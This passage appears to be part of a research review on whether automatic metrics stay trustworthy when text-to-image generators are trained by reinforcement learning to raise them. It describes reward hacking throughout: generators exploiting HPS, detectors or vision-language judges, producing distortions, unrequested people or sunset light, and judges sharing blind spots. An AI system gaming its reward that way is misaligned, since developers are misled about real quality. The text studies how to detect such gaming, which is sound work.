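Papers and product pages often show the highest-scoring image out of many. Its score is not evidence of quality, because the image was chosen for that score. In experiments by Riise and colleagues, the 2-billion-parameter version of Infinity had an average ImageReward of 0.94, and the 8-billion-parameter version had 1.14. Picking the best of 390 images by ImageReward raised the smaller model's score to 1.52, well above the larger model's, but its CLIPScore was 0.72, no higher than the larger model's 0.73.

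Anyone publishing images chosen this way should therefore state the metric and the number of candidates, and print a random image from the same prompt beside each one. Claiming that the selected images are more faithful requires ratings from people who don't know which image the metric picked. Checking the picks with a second vision-language model isn't enough, because Qwen3-VL accepted many faulty ones.

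For a handful of prompts, a person can choose the images, since looking through eight per prompt takes little time. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, people looking through eight images found a correct one for 79.1% of the prompts. When the two automatic judges chose from the same eight, people accepted 69.8% of the choices. The first figure may be too high, because the person who searched also decided what counted as correct.

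## Testing on images from generators trained to raise the metric

Unlike best-of-n, training on a metric changes the generator itself, so it can end up producing mostly images that it once made rarely. Human ratings of the original generator's images include few like these, so a metric that agreed well with those ratings may misjudge the new images.

### How training makes rare images common

Several of the studies below use Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares images of the same prompt. In the version that Zhang and Liu (2026) study in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, the generator makes 24 images for a prompt, the metric scores them, and each image gets an advantage:

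advantage = (image's score − group's average score) / group's standard deviation

Training makes images with positive advantages more likely and images with negative ones less likely. A KL divergence penalty limits how far the generator can move from the original.

In the earlier example, 0.1% of images are exploits, with a metric score of +5 and a true quality of −2. Only about one group in 42 would contain an exploit, but its advantage in that group would be about 3.4, compared with about 1.2 for the best ordinary image. Training would therefore strongly reinforce the exploit, and each such update would make exploits more likely in later groups.

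The end point of this process has a simple formula. If training reached the best possible trade-off between score and penalty, each image's probability would become

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. The table applies this to the example.

| Penalty β | Share of exploits | Average metric score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.005 | −0.002 |
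| 2 | 1.1% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 8.3% | 1.33 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 74.9% | 4.25 | −1.15 |

As the penalty weakens, quality first improves and then collapses, as in the overoptimisation curves for language models, while the metric score keeps rising.

The formula only reweights images the generator could already make. Real training can go further, because the same network handles all prompts and what it learns on some carries over to others. Zhang and Liu compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before and after training to raise its GenEval score. They made 32 images for each of 553 prompts that were not in the training set.

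| Skill | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 84% | 98% |
| Two objects | 50% | 95% |
| Counting | 55% | 94% |
| Colours | 71% | 89% |
| Position | 16% | 94% |
| Binding (two coloured objects) | 37% | 79% |

For 31 of the position prompts, none of the original generator's 32 images was correct. After training, 93% of the images for those prompts were correct. The original generator could draw the objects, but when it drew both, it arranged them as the prompt asked only 5% of the time. Training made this rare layout common. The layout was correct here, but training would also make a wrong layout common if the metric rewarded it.

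These percentages come from the same kind of detector that supplied the reward, and Zhang and Liu found prompts on which it gives misleading results. Given the prompt "a purple bear", the original generator draws a purple toy, which the detector labels "teddy bear" and rejects. Ordinary Flow-GRPO training did not change this. A version trained without the penalty drew the kind of bear that the detector accepts, always in the same pale style. The images were already purple before training, and the score on that prompt rose because the generator had learned the detector's categories.

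### Janus-Pro trained on four rewards

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, followed a range of metrics while training on some of them. They trained Janus-Pro, an open image generator, in four ways:

- on HPS;
- on an object detector, Grounding DINO (GDino);
- on ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt;
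- on HPS and GDino together.

Training lasted about 3,000 steps, and the researchers tracked eight metrics throughout. Three were the rewards used in training. The others were PickScore, VQAScore, an aesthetic predictor, DeQA (scores image quality) and UnifiedReward (scores quality and faithfulness together).

When GDino or ORM was the reward, its own score rose steadily, while HPS, aesthetic and DeQA scores clearly fell. When HPS was the reward, HPS and aesthetic scores rose, but the GDino and ORM scores, which measure composition, dropped. Hong and colleagues plot only the first 1,200 steps of the HPS run because its metrics began to collapse soon afterwards. Combining HPS with GDino gave smaller, steadier gains. VQAScore, PickScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any of the four rewards.

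They conclude that the generator was learning to score well on each particular reward without really improving. The flat VQAScore supports this, but it could also mean that VQAScore missed real improvements. Nobody rated the images during training, so we can't tell from the curves which explanation is right.

Results for the finished generators are more mixed. Hong and colleagues tested them on two benchmarks that use other judges. In WISE, GPT-4o grades images for prompts that require world knowledge, such as the traditional food of a festival. LMM4LMM uses fine-tuned models as judges. Each cell lists the result for the 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro first, then the 7-billion-parameter one.

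| Training reward | Match to prompt (WISE) | Match to prompt (LMM4LMM) | Realism (WISE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 / 0.434 | 0.506 / 0.542 | 0.355 / 0.547 |
| HPS | 0.296 / 0.416 | 0.507 / 0.521 | 0.452 / 0.475 |
| GDino | 0.291 / 0.445 | 0.537 / 0.557 | 0.410 / 0.517 |
| ORM | 0.321 / 0.442 | 0.542 / 0.556 | 0.475 / 0.580 |
| HPS + GDino | 0.319 / 0.478 | 0.537 / 0.554 | 0.481 / 0.570 |

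Training on GDino or ORM improved the match to the prompt on both benchmarks and for both generator sizes, so at least some of the gain seems real. HPS training helped the smaller generator on WISE but made the larger one worse on both benchmarks. Realism fell only for the larger generator, and only when the reward was HPS or GDino alone. These overall scores combine many kinds of prompt, so they are weak evidence about binding, relations or counting in particular.

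### Distorted shapes and unfaithful pictures

Hong and colleagues also looked at the images. HPS produced oversaturated colours, and the detector and ORM produced simple scenes centred on the objects. All four rewards left the images with distorted shapes, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

To test whether metrics detect such defects, they collected 202 pairs of images, each with a clean and a distorted image for the same prompt. A metric gets one point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie. Their own metric, ArtifactReward, is a vision-language model with an instruction tuned to find these defects.

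| Metric | Clean image higher | Tie | Distorted image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

HPS, which is meant to predict what people prefer, did no better than guessing. ArtifactReward's lead is less surprising, since Hong and colleagues tuned its instruction on about 200 images labelled for this kind of defect.

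The low figures for GDino and ORM may not be failures, because a bent tennis racket still matches a prompt for a tennis racket. If the prompt asks for a bird above a pair of scissors and both images show that, a faithfulness metric should score them equally, as GDino did for one pair with that prompt. When GDino scored the two images in a pair differently, it favoured the clean one 46 times out of 59. Hu and colleagues told TIFA160's raters to ignore image quality, so those raters might well have tied many of these pairs too.

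The objection applies to only some distortions. If the prompt asks for two balls and duplication produces three, the image has a counting error. An image of a bear's head on a human body may lack the bear the prompt asked for. A metric should give images like these lower scores. The 202 pairs don't separate such errors from distortions that don't affect faithfulness to the prompt, so the accuracies can't show how many faithfulness errors each metric missed.

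A metric is unreliable if training on it raises the score while making the images less faithful to their prompts. If the images instead become more faithful but uglier, the metric may be measuring faithfulness correctly, and the developer needs to add a second reward for quality.

Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) show an example of the first kind in *AutoRubric-T2I*. The prompt asked for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. After 500 steps of training on HPSv3, the generator added an unrequested person and got the arrangement wrong, yet the image still received a high HPSv3 score. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) also reports added people, along with a drift towards anime. There, PickScore, which was not the reward, rose with the reward at first and later stalled or fell.

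*The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) illustrates the second kind. Its training method scored about the same as Flow-GRPO on benchmarks, but did much better when people compared the images. It won 70% of image-quality comparisons when PickScore was the reward, and 85.3% of aesthetic comparisons when the reward was for rendering text correctly.

Training can also change images in ways the metric does not check. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, trained generators on prompts that a vision-language critic had rewritten to correct errors. As a stress test, they told the critic to add sunset light to every rewritten prompt. With two existing training methods, at least 82% of the resulting images had sunset light. One of these methods still raised Qwen-Image's score on GenEval 2 from 31.8 to 37.6, because Soft-TIFA checks only for things in the prompt.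 The score may have reflected the objects and counts correctly, but a user would soon notice the sunset light in most of the images.

### When a second judge confirms the gain

A developer can check a gain by scoring the images with a metric that played no part in training. Li and colleagues did this for their method, Hindsight Twins, which trains on the difference between two versions of the critic's prompt, one with the correct detail and one with the error. The critic, Qwen3-VL-32B, and GenEval 2's official judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, are from the same family and could easily make the same mistakes. Li and colleagues therefore added a judge from another family, InternVL3.5-38B, and the older GenEval detector. Each cell shows the score before training, then the score after.

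| Generator | Soft-TIFA GM (Qwen3-VL-8B) | InternVL3.5-38B | GenEval detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 33.9 → 45.3 | 50.4 → 59.2 | 73.9 → 77.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 19.6 → 30.7 | 35.4 → 47.9 | 67.3 → 74.1 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 23.5 → 25.4 | 40.9 → 43.9 | 76.4 → 77.5 |

Every generator improved according to all three judges, and FLUX.2-klein improved the least. The detector is the most useful judge here because it works so differently from the critic. Qwen-Image's accuracy also rose on each skill, from 74.6% to 89.8% on attributes, from 66.7% to 74.6% on counts and from 33.9% to 46.6% on actions.

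Kao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with HPSv3 as the reward. The overall score for short prompts rose from 65.3 to 68.8 on the TIIF benchmark but fell from 61.0 to 58.8 on *UniGenBench++*, and attribute scores moved in the same directions. Their own reward, AutoRubric-T2I, has a vision-language model score each image against a list of criteria learned from human choices. Training with it raised the overall scores to 71.6 on TIIF and 62.7 on *UniGenBench++*. The relation score rose by five points on *UniGenBench++* but fell by 0.4 on TIIF, so the improvement in relations is less certain than the overall one.

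Thirty people also looked at images for 20 prompts and chose the best of four, one from each of four generators. The AutoRubric-T2I generator won 44.8% of the choices (95% confidence interval 40.7% to 48.9%), compared with 25% expected by chance. The interval is about as wide as 600 independent choices would give, but there were only 20 prompts. If the generator's win rate varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 points, the interval would run from about 36% to 54%, still well above chance. But people chose the best image overall, so the result doesn't show that composition improved.

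*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a method that trains a generator on several metrics at once, with a separate target for each prompt. Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts and preferred the trained generator to the original 76% of the time. This evidence has a similar gap, because the annotators judged faithfulness and visual appeal together.

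Ba and colleagues also show that a single check partway through training may miss harm that appears later. When they trained on CLIP alone, the CLIP score was up 3.4% at step 200, while two preference scorers, HPS and HP, had changed by less than 0.1%. By step 400, the CLIP score was up 7.3%, but HPS was down 2.8% and HP was down 4.4%.

*CAST* (Yu and Lu, 2026) rewards each requested detail separately and directs the training signal to the part of the image where that detail appears. Its main gain, a rise of 2.8 points in the GenEval 2 score on both FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image, has no independent check, because the same frozen Qwen3-VL-8B, using the same Soft-TIFA scoring, supplied both the training reward and the final score. Scores on a second benchmark, *Qwen-Image-Bench*, rose by 0.6 points for each model, which suggests that overall quality didn't suffer but doesn't confirm that the counts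 and positions are right.

A higher total score can hide problems, as it did with two methods Yu and Lu used for comparison. Training on the best three of 64 images per prompt raised Qwen-Image's GenEval 2 score by 1.3 points but lowered its Qwen-Image-Bench score by 1.1. Flow-GRPO with a single GenEval 2 reward raised the total by 1.6 points but lowered the position score by 1.0.

A preference scorer would have been a weak substitute for a second faithfulness judge. Yu and Lu found that, on images of the same prompt from four strong generators, PickScore and GenEval 2 ranked the two images in a pair the same way only 52.5% to 56.7% of the time.

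### When two judges share a blind spot

Suppose that 60% of a generator's images are faithful, and that two judges each accept all of these and 10% of the faulty ones. Both give the generator 64%. Now suppose that training on the first judge only replaces each faulty image with another faulty one that this judge accepts. The first judge's score rises to 100%. If the second judge's mistakes are unrelated to the first's, its score stays at 64%, and the developer can see that something is wrong. If the second judge accepts 60% of the new faulty images, its score rises to 84%, and the developer sees a 20-point gain even though no more images are faithful than before.

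*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* measured a bias of this sort using human labels. One of its judges combined GenEval's rules and colour classifier with a new object detector that had not been used in training. This judge accepted 89.7% of the correct images from a generator trained on the GenEval reward, but only 78.9% of the correct images that best-of-16 had selected from the untrained generator. As a result, it gave the trained generator a lead of 10.8 points, compared with 5.5 points under human labels. The bias was largest on prompts with colours, and replacing the shared colour classifier didn't remove it.

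Judges with different names can also share components. The same paper notes that InternVL3.5-8B contains a Qwen3 language model. If the 38-billion-parameter version does too, the agreement between InternVL and Qwen3-VL in the Hindsight Twins results is weaker evidence than it seems, and the GenEval detector's agreement matters more.

Changing the type of judge helps, but not always. Qwen3-VL's overall acceptance rate was close to people's for the generator trained with a detector, but not for the images InternVL picked. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) also found in *Fooling the LVLM Judges* that images edited to mislead can inflate the scores vision-language judges give.

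The largest gain from training on GenEval was on prompts that specify a position, and people confirmed it. They accepted 92% of the trained generator's images for these prompts. When given eight images per prompt from the original generator, they found a correct one for only 52% of the prompts, so the true gain for a single image was at least 40 points. GenEval had by then drifted well away from human judgments, mostly because it rejected images that matched their prompts. Such mistakes can slow training without rewarding the wrong layout.

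### Rating images during training

A direct test would collect human ratings as the training goes on:

1. **Fix the stages in advance.** Save the generator before training and at four later points, chosen by training step. At least one should come after the metric's score has levelled off.
2. **Use new prompts, sorted by skill.** Take 100 prompts each for binding, spatial relations, actions and counting, none of them from the training set. Generate one image per prompt at every stage, from the same starting noise.
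3. **Hide the stage and the score.** Mix the stages in random order, and give all five images of a prompt to the same raters, so that a strict rater affects every stage equally.
4. **Ask about faithfulness and quality separately.** Raters answer a yes/no question for each requested detail, then say whether the objects are well formed. They also note any prominent additions, such as people or sunset light.
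5. **Score the same images automatically.** Use the training metric and a second judge of a different type.
6. **Include a control.** Add images from a generator of similar quality that nobody trained on the metric. If the metric makes as many mistakes on these, the cause is probably drift rather than optimisation.

With three raters per image, the five stages need 6,000 sets of answers (400 prompts × 5 stages × 3 raters). Ghosh and colleagues collected the same number to validate GenEval, though the longer questions would cost more.

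A hundred prompts per skill are enough to detect gains as large as those in Zhang and Liu's table. If the verdict changes between two stages for 30% of prompts, the standard error of the difference is √0.30/√100, or 5.5 points, so only changes of about 11 points or more would be distinguishable from noise. To detect a late fall of five points, a team would need more than 400 prompts for that skill.

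The most informative result is the share of faulty images that the metric accepts at each stage of training. Overall agreement with people can stay almost the same when this share changes. Suppose that half of the images are faithful at first, and the metric accepts 90% of these and 20% of the faulty ones. It agrees with people 85% of the time. Later, 80% of the images are faithful, and the metric accepts 90% of these and 40% of the faulty ones. Agreement is still 84%, although the metric accepts faulty images at twice the earlier rate. A correlation would be even harder to interpret, because images generated from the same prompt tend to become more alike during training.

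No published study seems to have done all of this with human ratings of composition. Hong and colleagues followed training closely, but used automatic metrics. Zhang and Liu separated the skills, but used the reward's own rules to decide which images were correct. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* comes closest, since its raters judged composition without knowing which generator had made each image, and it reports results by prompt type. But it tested only the finished generator, so it can't show whether human ratings of faithfulness had peaked earlier in training.
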